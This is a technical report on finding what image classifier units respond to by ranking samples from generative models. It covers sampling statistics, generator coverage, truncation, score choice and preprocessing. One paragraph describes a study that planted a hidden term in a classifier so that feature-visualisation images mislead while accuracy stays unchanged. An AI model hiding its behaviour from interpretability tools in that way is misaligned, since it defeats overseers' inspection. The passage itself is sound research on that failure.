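# Finding what a classifier responds to by ranking samples from a generative model

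## The method and the question it answers

Ranking generated samples is a way to find out what an image classifier has learned. A *classifier* is a trained neural network that assigns scores to its inputs, for example one score for each kind of object it can recognise. To study one, a researcher generates many images with a second network, runs each through the classifier, and looks at the ones that score highest. Neuroscientists used an earlier version of this idea in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that edges at a certain orientation made the cell fire strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of methods for artificial networks, begins with that experiment.

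Suppose a classifier has been trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, each annotated with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A researcher wants to know what makes one *unit* of the network, meaning a single output or internal neuron, respond. The researcher generates 10,000 faces with StyleGAN, a network that turns 512 random numbers into a photorealistic face, and records the unit's response to each. The researcher then puts the 25 highest-scoring faces in a five-by-five grid, next to a grid of 25 faces picked at random from the same 10,000. If 21 of the top faces wear glasses and only two of the random ones do, the researcher can hypothesize that the unit responds to glasses. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) studied a CelebA classifier with the second version of StyleGAN, but they found their faces by following gradients rather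 than by sampling.

A unit's *activation* is the number it returns for a given image, and the samples are ranked by this number. In image networks, a unit is often a channel, which applies one pattern detector at every position in the image. Szabó and colleagues averaged the channel's values over the positions to get a single number. When the unit is one of the classifier's outputs, researchers often use the *logit*, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability.

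StyleGAN is a *generator*, a trained model that turns random numbers into images. It is trained together with a second network, the *discriminator*, in a generative adversarial network (GAN). The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The list of random numbers used to generate an image is its *latent vector*. Each number usually comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the distribution of the whole vector is the *prior*. After training, sampling requires only the generator.

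### The procedure

Write $G$ for the generator, $a$ for the activation of the chosen unit and $p(z)$ for the prior. A run has four steps.

1. Draw $N$ latent vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$ independently from $p(z)$.
2. Turn each one into an image, $x_i = G(z_i)$.
3. Pass each image through the classifier and record the score $s_i = a(G(z_i))$.
4. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the $k$ images at the top.

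In one line, with $s_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th largest score, the selected set is

$$S_k = \{\, G(z_i) : a(G(z_i)) \ge s_{(k)} \,\}, \qquad z_i \sim p(z).$$

In the run with faces, $N$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 25. The general method is called Monte Carlo selection, and with $k = 1$ it is best-of-$N$. Neither network changes during the run, and no step needs a gradient, so a researcher who can only submit images to the classifier and read its scores can still use the method.

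Several projects have used these steps as part of something larger. *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) describes 180,000 StyleGAN faces, each stored with its latent vector and the label that a race classifier gave it. The attack in *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022), which aims to recover what a classifier has stored about the classes in its training data, usually starts from 2,000 latent vectors and, for each class, keeps the 200 whose images score highest. Neuroscientists have used the same steps with a model of the brain instead of a classifier. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* reports a system that generates 100 images for each of 1,000 object categories, predicts a brain region's response to each image, and averages the predictions by category to find the most promising categories. Both the attack and the brain study then used the highest scorers as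 starting points for a gradient-based search. The method in this report omits that search and treats the top-ranked samples as the result.

### What the selected images are a sample of

The 25 faces in the grid are, to a close approximation, random draws from the generator's own distribution *given that* the activation is high. If $t$ is the score at which the cut falls, the latent vectors behind them follow

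$$p(z \mid a(G(z)) \ge t) = \frac{p(z)}{\Pr[a(G(z)) \ge t]} \quad \text{where } a(G(z)) \ge t,$$

and zero elsewhere. Statisticians will recognise a simple case of rejection sampling, which *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) applies to GANs for a different purpose, to bring generated images closer to the real data. In rejection sampling one draws from an easy distribution and keeps each draw with a probability that depends on how much more common it ought to be in the target distribution. Here that probability is one above the cut and zero below it.

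This is an approximation because the researcher fixes $k$ in advance and the scores determine $t$, so the cutoff varies slightly from run to run. The error is small because, barring ties, given the score ranked $k+1$, the top $k$ images are exactly independent draws from the part of the generator's distribution that lies above that score.

The grid therefore preserves the proportions found among the generator's high-activation faces. If bearded faces are three times as common as clean-shaven ones in that group, about three quarters of the grid will have beards, even if the clean-shaven faces score slightly higher on average. This makes the result quite different from the input that maximises the activation. For example, one generated face in 200 might have a broad smile and drive the unit to 8, while one in ten million has a distorted mouth and drives it to 12, and all others score below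 5. A run of 10,000 would then contain about 50 smiling faces, which would fill the grid, and would have roughly one chance in a thousand of containing a distorted one. The distorted face is the generator's true maximum, and the maximum over all possible images may be something that no generator of faces would produce.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Diverse feature visualizations* that the single image with the strongest response gives a very incomplete picture of a unit's computation, because it doesn't show what could change without lowering the response. A set of high-scoring images can show this. For example, if the set includes glasses-wearers of both sexes in varied lighting, then sex and lighting can change while the response stays high.

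Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, go further and study the set itself. Their inverse set contains every natural-looking input that gives the neuron an activation between two chosen values. For the "volcano" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier, they generated 500 images in each of several activation ranges. Volcanoes appeared in both the highest and lowest ranges, but the high-scoring images had far more lava and smoke. A researcher who looked only at the highest range would have seen volcanoes with lava and could not have told which of the two affected the score. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán used optimisation to make their images differ from one another so that they would cover the set, whereas ranking leaves each kind of image as common as the generator makes it.

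### Two older ways to find high-scoring images

The direct way to learn what excites a unit is to build an image for the purpose. Activation maximisation, which Nguyen and colleagues credit to Erhan, Bengio and others, looks for $x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$. It starts from an image of random pixels and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

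The step size $\epsilon$ is chosen by trial and error, and the search stops at a target activation or after a set number of steps. The search uses the same calculus as training the network, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

On its own, this search tends to work badly. Nguyen and colleagues show that for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output it produces high-frequency noise, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but no person would. If the search starts from a real photograph instead, it may produce an adversarial example, such as a picture that still looks like a school bus to a person but that the network labels "ostrich".

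CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so the search has more than 150,000 numbers to adjust. Only a minute share of the possible settings are photographs. The classifier trained only on photographs, but it returns a score for any setting, and the formula above does not restrict the search to photographs. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) explains that maximisation moves the image out of the natural set and into a region where pixels can be random. Researchers call an input *in-distribution* when it is of a kind that a stated source of data produces with ordinary frequency. The bell-pepper noise is far from in-distribution relative to the photographs the classifier learned from.

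A further problem with adjusting pixels one by one is that adding another patch of shiny green skin raises the score more easily than forming one coherent pepper. Penalising roughness and extreme pixel values, or blurring the image slightly at every step, makes the results much easier to recognise. But in the examples Nguyen and colleagues collected, many of these images still had pieces of pepper scattered across the frame.

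The other established practice avoids unrealistic images by using existing photographs. The researcher runs a dataset through the network and looks at the images that excite the unit most, commonly the top nine. But the dataset is finite, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it may lack many informative images. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán add that an outside researcher may not know which data the network trained on. They also observe that a unit can respond to certain aspects of a training image even when no image in the set contains enough of them to excite it strongly.

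Ranking generated samples sits between these two. Like the dataset search, it only selects and never alters an image to please the unit, so each winner is as realistic as the generator's output in that region happens to be, which is a promise with conditions. Like the pixel search, it can produce pictures that no archive contains, and the supply runs out only when the computing budget does. (Latent optimisation, which climbs the gradient in the generator's latent vector instead of in the pixels, is a close neighbour on the other side.)

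Ranking generated samples has some of the same weaknesses as searching a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and a generated image of the same scene is just as ambiguous. Someone must still turn a grid of pictures into a description, and 25 images can miss a rarer kind of picture that activates the same unit.

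### Three questions about a unit

Ranked samples directly address what the unit responds to among ordinary inputs. People who look at a grid of these samples may also want to know what input would activate the unit most, or what the classifier relies on when it makes a decision, but the samples give only indirect evidence about these questions.

The images come from the generator's normal running, so they are ordinary for the generator, and the ranking shows what the ones that activate the unit most strongly look like.Eextending the finding to real photographs requires assuming that the unit treats generated images much as it treats real ones. *CoSy* (2024) offers some support for this. For each classifier, the test took 50 object classes, generated 50 images of each from a text description, and compared the output for the correct class on generated and natural images. The two sets of activations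 overlapped strongly, with the median slightly higher for the generated images. This is reassuring about typical images, but it is weaker evidence about the top quarter of one percent, which are the images a ranking selects.

Ranking starts from high activation and looks at what the images contain. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a related check that tests the reverse conditional probability. It starts from a proposed concept, generates images of it from a text prompt with fresh random noise each time, and measures how reliably they push the unit past the threshold for its top 1% of activations. The two methods can give different results. If a unit responds to one uncommon style of glasses frame, for example, nearly all of its top faces might have glasses even though most faces with glasses don't activate it strongly.

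An optimiser is the right tool for finding the highest possible activation. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes a search for the input that would most excite a single voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a scan, and deliberately does not restrict the search to natural-looking pictures. The resulting input need not reflect how a unit behaves on ordinary images, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added to each unit in one layer of an image classifier an extra term that stays at zero for every activation natural images reach and switches on only above that range. Optimised images exceed the range, usually by a wide margin. With the term added, all 512 units in the layer yielded nearly identical optimised pictures, while the network's accuracy on natural images did not change. A ranking of generated images whose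 activations stayed within the natural range would have described the units' normal behaviour correctly but missed the planted behaviour, because the extra term would have stayed at zero.

The question about decisions is the one people are most likely to answer too quickly from a grid. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites a distinction between an interpretation, which maps an abstract concept such as a predicted class into a form people can understand, and an explanation, which identifies the features that contributed to a decision about a particular example. A grid of top faces is an interpretation. If many of the faces wear glasses, the unit might detect glasses or something that tends to appear with them. *Brain2GAN*, which used StyleGAN faces to study the primate visual system, notes that the generator's latent space reproduces patterns in its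 training data, where older-looking people wear glasses more often than younger-looking ones. A unit that responds to age could therefore fill the grid with glasses. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018) describes the same problem with a particle physics classifier and prefers gradient ascent because patterns among high-scoring inputs may be only mildly correlated with whatever the network selects on.

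Settling what a network responds to requires an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees without birds. They then used an image editor to erase the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird.

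## Choosing the generator and the score

A ranking can only return images that the generator produces, so the choice of generator limits what the method can find. The score determines which of those images rank highest. Two easy choices, downloading a popular generator and sorting by the classifier's output probability, can each ruin the results.

### What the generator learned from

The generator's training images should resemble the images the classifier will be used on. The best-known version of StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, 70,000 portraits from Flickr, whereas CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. If a unit in a CelebA classifier responds to the logo-covered backdrops of film premieres, FFHQ-style portraits will rarely activate it. The grid will still fill up, but with the closest matches the generator can make.

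Training the generator on the classifier's own dataset removes that mismatch, but both networks then learn the same correlations, so features that occur together are as hard to separate as age and glasses in the earlier example. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) note in *DEXTER*, a paper on explaining classifiers with generated images, that CelebA's "blonde" class contains few men. A generator trained on CelebA therefore probably won't produce enough blond men for the researcher to tell whether a unit responds to hair colour alone.

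Shared features are a more direct problem because they can make a result circular. For example, StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses features from networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training pushes the generator toward images that are hard to tell from real photographs using those features. Suppose a researcher studies one of the same networks, finds that generated peppers activate its "bell pepper" output as strongly as real ones do, and concludes that the generated images are a fair substitute for photographs. The agreement is weak evidence, because the training objective already favoured it. A classifier that played no part in the generator's training would provide a better test.

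Text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written prompt, can share features in a less obvious way. Many of them process the prompt with the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* that CLIP's image half recognises teachers partly by their classrooms. They tested this with pictures from Flux.1-dev, which also uses a CLIP text encoder. Comparing pictures of the same subject with and without the suspected cue reduced this problem. If they had only ranked pictures for the prompt "a teacher", the classrooms in the top 25 could have come from either half of CLIP.

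Some generators also take a class label. BigGAN, for instance, can generate images of any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a generator without labels produced all the classes equally often, 10,000 samples would contain only about ten volcanoes, too few to fill a grid of 25. With a label, all 10,000 can be volcanoes. The top-ranked samples will then be volcanoes too, so only their differences from the other volcanoes in the run are informative. Labels are less useful for an internal unit whose preferences are unknown, because choosing one means guessing what the unit responds to. Spreading the samples evenly over the classes avoids this.

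### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is how real individual generated images look. Coverage is how much of the variety in the real data the generator can reproduce. A generator that only makes the same perfectly realistic face has perfect fidelity but almost no coverage.

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) showed that a single number cannot separate these two kinds of failure and proposed two measures instead. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) gave them simpler definitions. Precision is the probability that a random generated image falls within the range of the real images, and recall is the probability that a random real image falls within the range of the generated ones.

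To estimate these probabilities, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues take 50,000 images of each kind and run them through VGG-16, an older image classifier. They keep a list of its internal values for each image, called a feature vector. Around each real vector they draw a sphere that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour, and the union of these spheres, $R$, approximates the region that real images occupy. The generated vectors give a second region, $Q$, in the same way. With $r_i$ for the real vectors, $g_j$ for the generated ones and $n$ for the number of each,

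$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_j \in R], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i \in Q],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Low recall is usually a worse fault than low precision when ranking samples, because a researcher can often see that a face is distorted but can't see that a kind of face is missing. Recall can also vary widely between classes in the same generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN's lemons and broccoli had high precision but very low recall, although both classes had good scores on FID, the most widely quoted single-number measure. A run on either class would search only a small part of that class's variety in ImageNet.

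Recall checks whether any generated images are near a real one, but a run of 10,000 samples also depends on how many there are. Suppose 100 real photographs show people in similar diving masks, and only one generated image does. The sphere around that image may be large enough to contain all 100 photographs, and recall would then count all of them as covered. To correct for this, *CADMA* (2026) proposes a measure of the same name that pairs real images with nearby generated ones, using each image at most once. Its coverage score is the share of real images in the largest possible pairing, so the diving masks would contribute one match instead of 100.

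In tests with known answers, CADMA's score was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.213 for the older recall measure. Even so, these scores are better suited to comparing generators than to stating what fraction of real images a generator can make. *Position* (2025), by Ossi Räisä and two co-authors, applied simple checks with precise pass criteria to the measures then available, and every measure failed many of them. CADMA is newer, but its results also depend on the network that supplies the features.

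### What generators leave out

A mode is a cluster of similar images in the data, and a generator that makes too few images from a cluster, or none, has *dropped* that mode. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for dropped modes by comparing the average area that each kind of object occupied in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They measured these areas with a network that labels each pixel with one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN matched the real proportions of objects in bedrooms much more closely than two older GANs, but it still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

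To see what happened to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues also took photographs that contained them and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over latent vectors tends to get stuck in a deep generator, so they searched over the values passed to its later layers. Those layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so if they cannot reproduce an object, neither can the whole generator. The reconstructions omitted objects such as people and fences entirely, rather than showing distorted versions of them.

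This can make a ranking misleading. If a unit responds to fences, the church generator will supply few of them, and the top 25 may be clean, plausible images of churches that share some weaker trigger, such as rows of narrow windows. Someone looking only at those images could not tell that the generator rarely produces fences. Newer GANs have gaps too. CADMA's tests included 25,000 images from a StyleGAN-XL model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The model produced too many red cars and few ostrich-like birds, and failed to produce roosters or old-style aircraft.

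Sometimes a generator can't produce a whole class because its training set never included it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*, describe how methods that search a GAN's latent space for such a class tend to return images of whichever training class drives the target output highest. A ranking draws on the same images, so it should fail in the same way. If a generator has never trained on zebras, its top images for "zebra" might be horses, and a researcher unaware of the gap could report that the classifier confuses the two.

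Zhang and colleagues nevertheless remove the target class from the generator's training data, so that any details of that class in the results have to come from the classifier. If the generator had trained on zebras, a convincing zebra might get its details from those training images instead. Their method, ProbeGAN, trains a new GAN whose objective includes the target activation, and it generates unseen classes with much higher quality than earlier methods.

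ProbeGAN cannot replace ranking, however, because the classifier shapes the generator, so the images are not independent of the classifier. For ranking, it is more practical to keep zebras in the training set and draw a narrower conclusion. The stripes on the high-scoring zebras are then uninformative, but the researcher can still learn something about the unit from a consistent difference between high-scoring and low-scoring zebras.

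### Truncation

Many GANs offer a setting that trades coverage for fidelity after training. Known as *truncation*, it draws latent vectors closer to the centre of their distribution. StyleGAN first converts the random vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, and truncation usually replaces $w$ with

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}),$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ and $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$ every sample has the same vector.

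Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the effect of truncation on StyleGAN's faces. At $\psi = 0$, precision was high and recall was zero, and as $\psi$ rose, precision fell and recall increased. One heavily truncated version produced good faces with similar colours, poses and backgrounds. A more varied version produced more hats and sunglasses, but also some distorted faces.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling*, offer an explanation for the gain in quality. They drew 10,000 latent vectors, found the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how often each vector appeared on these lists. The few vectors that appeared 50 times or more, which they call hubs, nearly always gave good images, while those that appeared once or never gave mostly poor ones. They argue that hubs lie where samples are densest, so the generator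 is trained more on that region. Hubs also tend to cluster around the average, and truncation moves every sample towards it.

Researchers use a ranking to find unusual samples, though, and truncation makes them rarer. Suppose a unit's activation rises linearly along one direction in the space of $w$ and follows a normal distribution across samples. Without truncation, about 13 of 10,000 samples will score at least three standard deviations above the average. Setting $\psi$ to 0.7 shrinks the spread to 70%, so the same score is 4.3 standard deviations above the average. A researcher would need roughly 110,000 samples to expect one that high.

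The lost images may include ones the researcher wanted. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues sorted 1,000 StyleGAN faces by an estimate of realism, hats, microphones and varied backgrounds often appeared among the least realistic. A researcher looking for units that respond to accessories needs those images despite their flaws.

A run should therefore normally use $\psi = 1$. Demonstration code may truncate by default, so the setting is worth checking. The pictures in papers are a poor guide to what untruncated samples look like, because researchers almost always show images from a model with reduced variety, even when they optimise their scores on the full one, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remark. If too many samples are unusable, *clamping* does less harm than lowering $\psi$, because it moves only the outlying vectors, to the edge of a denser region. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that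 clamping generally gave the best trade-off, although it still cuts off the extremes.

### Diffusion and text-to-image models

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models to generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. The ranking procedure stays the same, except that the initial noise replaces the GAN's latent vector.

Diffusion models usually have wider coverage than GANs. On ImageNet, *CADMA* reports an average coverage score of 0.71 for six diffusion models and 0.53 for three GANs. On FFHQ faces, a diffusion model scored 0.61, StyleGAN-XL 0.48 and a 2020 version of StyleGAN2 0.28. But on bedrooms, the original StyleGAN from 2019 scored 0.47, slightly ahead of an early diffusion model at 0.44.

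The extra coverage comes with slower generation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 50,000 large images of faces with StyleGAN in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Carnemolla and colleagues took about 15 seconds to generate 100 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and write a report on them. At those rates, 10,000 samples would take under three minutes with StyleGAN and about 25 minutes with Stable Diffusion. The comparison is rough because the hardware may differ and the second figure includes the report. Faster variants can lose the extra coverage. A consistency model, which is designed to generate an image in very few steps, scored 0.29 on bedrooms in CADMA's tests, against 0.69 for the best diffusion model.

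Diffusion models also have a setting, called *guidance*, that somewhat resembles truncation. It strengthens the influence of the class label or prompt, which makes images more realistic and more typical. In CADMA's tests, stronger guidance raised one model's precision from 0.73 to 0.93. Its coverage score rose from 0.79 to 0.83 because more of its images fell within the range of real ones. But the measure of surplus images in regions that already had enough also rose, from 0.04 to 0.15. Average scores can improve even when some rare images are lost, so weak guidance seems safer for a ranking.

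With a text-to-image model, the researcher also has to write prompts, and these become part of the experiment. If the researcher uses prompt $c$ for a share $\pi_c$ of the samples, the run draws from

$$p(x) = \sum_c \pi_c \, p(x \mid c).$$

The proportions in the top 25 partly reflect the list of prompts. If half the prompts mention a beach, a top 25 full of beaches is weak evidence that the unit responds to sand.

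Carnemolla and colleagues show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes and measured how many activated the intended class. Prompts containing only the class name averaged about 65 images in 100, compared with 60 for longer descriptions written by ChatGPT, 40 for captions from an earlier explanation method, and 75 for prompts that the researchers had optimised against the classifier. The gain from optimisation was largest for 15 classes that the classifier recognises partly by incidental features such as backgrounds, where the figure rose from 43 with the class name to 63. A class name apparently leaves out much of what such a classifier responds to. For example, none of the five most important features for the classifier's "dog sled" output included a sled.

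Good prompts can greatly reduce the number of samples needed when the researcher already has a hypothesis. Lad, Franke and colleagues studied computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026). For each neuron, they found the 15 most activating of 1.2 million photographs, had a language model describe what they had in common, and generated new pictures from the description. In V4, a middle stage of the visual system, the new pictures drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Randomly chosen photographs did so for about 10%. But the prompts came from an earlier ranking of real photographs, so they could only describe features that those photographs contained.

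Even a suitable prompt doesn't guarantee that the right objects appear. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) gave four text-to-image models the captions of real photographs. To compare the generated images with the photographs, they used a network that breaks an image down into 32,000 visual concepts and measured how strongly each concept appeared in the two sets. The models underproduced concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and overproduced others such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The four models, which include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, are now old, so a researcher using a newer one would have to repeat the comparison to find its gaps.

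### Probability, logit, margin or internal unit

The most familiar score is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class. A classifier with several classes usually computes it from the logits $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ with the softmax formula,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

With only two classes, this becomes $p_c = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the *margin*, the target class's logit minus the other class's. Raising the margin from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88, but raising it from 12 to 14 adds only about 0.000005, because the score has saturated near 1 and stronger evidence hardly changes it.

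Four invented images show the effect on a ranking for "cat" by a classifier that knows only cats and dogs.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Margin | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 12 | 0.999994 |
| B | 22 | 12 | 10 | 0.999955 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| D | 25 | 4 | 21 | 1 |

The last two probabilities are slightly below 1, but a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds them up to 1, because the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. The same happens for any margin above roughly 17, or above about 8 with the 16-bit numbers that many programs use for speed. If 300 of 10,000 samples tie at exactly 1, the program may fill the grid with the first 25 of those it generated.

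Logits avoid the rounding, but they produce a different order. Image B has the second-highest cat logit and the smallest margin, perhaps because it shows both a cat and a dog. A single logit measures evidence for the class without subtracting the evidence for other classes. Also, adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a standard training objective, which depends only on the probabilities, does not constrain the logits' overall level. If high-contrast images raise all the logits together, ranking by one logit will favour those images.

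A margin cancels any such common shift. It suits a question about two particular classes, such as what makes the classifier choose "wolf" over "husky", but the top images may be ones that look especially unlike a husky. To set one class against all the others, the researcher can rank by the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \ell_c - \log\sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}.$$

Ranking by log-odds gives the same order as ranking by the exact probability, and the log-odds do not saturate, provided the program computes them from the logits. If a classifier has a single output for a yes-or-no attribute, such as glasses in CelebA, that output's logit is already the log-odds.

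Carnemolla and colleagues score class outputs by the logarithm of the probability and internal units by their raw activation. The logarithm works well for raising a low class probability. For ranking images with high probabilities, it helps only if the software calculates it directly from the logits, because every probability rounded to 1 has a logarithm of 0.

Internal units don't pass through softmax, but a channel's values across the image still have to be combined into one score. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a combining function for this. Averaging, which Szabó and colleagues used, is only one option, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, in a unit with seven-by-seven positions, a small pair of glasses might produce a value of 9 at two positions and 0 at the other 47, while a faint texture produces 1 everywhere. The texture ranks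 higher by average (1 against 0.37), but the glasses rank higher by maximum (9 against 1). Averaging favours patterns that fill the frame, while the maximum finds small objects but can also pick up a stray response at a single position, so it is sensible to run both and compare the resulting grids.

### Matching the classifier's input

The researcher must convert the generated images to the format the classifier requires. Many generators produce pixel values from −1 to 1. Many ImageNet classifiers take values that have been scaled to between 0 and 1, then normalized by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for the red channel). A mid-grey pixel has the value 0 in the generator's output. Scaling changes its red value to 0.5, and normalizing changes that to (0.5 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 0.07. If the researcher forgets the scaling step, the result is about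 −2.1, which is the value for black, and every darker pixel falls outside the range of any photograph. The program will still return a ranking, without an error message.

The size and framing of the generated images also matter. StyleGAN's largest faces are 1,024 pixels wide, but many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide, so the faces have to be shrunk. Shrinking them by skipping pixels can create jagged edges and false textures, which some units may respond to. FFHQ and CelebA also crop faces differently, so a unit may respond to something near the edge of a CelebA photograph where a generated face has only hair. Lad and colleagues faced a stricter version of this problem because each neuron they studied responds to a limited part of the visual field. Before measuring a neuron's response, they shifted, scaled and rotated the generated pictures to suit its preferred position, size and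 orientation.

Researchers can catch most of these mistakes by saving some of the classifier's real test photographs in the same format as the generator's output, running them through the same code, and checking that the classifier reaches its usual accuracy.

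## How many samples to draw, and how far they reach

After choosing a generator and a score, a researcher must choose $N$, the number of samples to draw. Drawing more samples raises the highest score and makes rare kinds of image more likely to appear. The highest score usually rises slowly, whereas the chance of finding a rare feature depends on how large $N$ is relative to the feature's rarity.

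### How the best score grows

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one sample scores $s$ or less. Because the samples are independent, the probability that all $N$ of them do is

$$\Pr[\max \le s] = F(s)^N.$$

On average $N(1-F(s))$ samples score above $s$, so the highest score usually falls near the level where this number is 1.

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the chance that one is more than $s$ standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly like $e^{-s^2/2}$ for large $s$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $s \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

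The approximation is somewhat too high at practical sample sizes. It is in fact an upper limit on the expected maximum, as a short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) shows. For any positive number $\delta$, the quantity $e^{\delta \max}$ is one of the terms in the sum of all the $e^{\delta X_i}$, so it cannot exceed that sum. Each term averages $e^{\delta^2/2}$. Taking logarithms, with a standard inequality for averages, gives

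$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \frac{\ln N}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a more accurate formula, $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$, which works for up to 100 million samples. The table shows the formula's results and the score an image needs to enter the top 25.

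| Samples | Expected highest score | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | Score needed for the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Each further standard deviation requires multiplying the number of samples by a larger factor. Scores above four standard deviations are about 43 times as rare as scores above three, and scores above five are about 110 times as rare as scores above four. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-N selection, derives the general rule that this factor grows exponentially with the score already reached.

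The top score also varies by chance. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) estimates this variation at about $1/\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations, or 0.23 for 10,000 samples. Doubling the run to 20,000 samples raises the expected maximum by only 0.17 standard deviations. A difference between two units' best scores may therefore be due to chance, and the 25th-highest score is a steadier measure.

Activations need not be normally distributed, but there is a reason to start with that assumption. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, model the score for an attribute such as age as proportional to the latent vector's position along one direction. Since the latent vector is normally distributed, the score would be too. They tested this by looking for a flat boundary in latent space that would separate, for example, old faces from young ones.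 Across five attributes, the boundaries sorted between 75% and 90% of 480,000 random faces correctly, so the model is only approximate.

It also shows the limits of random sampling. Fewer than one latent vector in a million lies more than five units from any such boundary, so a random run would almost never include a face from beyond that distance. Shen and colleagues made such faces by pushing latent vectors outwards, and they no longer looked like the original person.

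### Heavier tails, limits and mixtures

How fast the best score grows depends on how quickly high scores become rare in the upper tail of the distribution. The expected maximum differs greatly among four simple distribution shapes, each in its own units.

| Distribution of scores | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
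| Normal | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, with average 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| Power law, where a score above $s$ has probability $s^{-4}$ | 3.9 | 12 | 39 |

If scores have a firm upper limit, extra samples soon barely raise the maximum. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 2.3 to the maximum. With a power-law tail, each tenfold increase multiplies the maximum, here by about 1.8, so a long run can keep finding much higher scores.

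According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, if the distribution of a sample's rescaled maximum settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape is Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Normal and exponential scores lead to the Gumbel, power laws to the Fréchet, and scores with a firm upper limit like the uniform's to the Weibull. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses these three cases to predict how often a language model's highest-scoring answer is correct.

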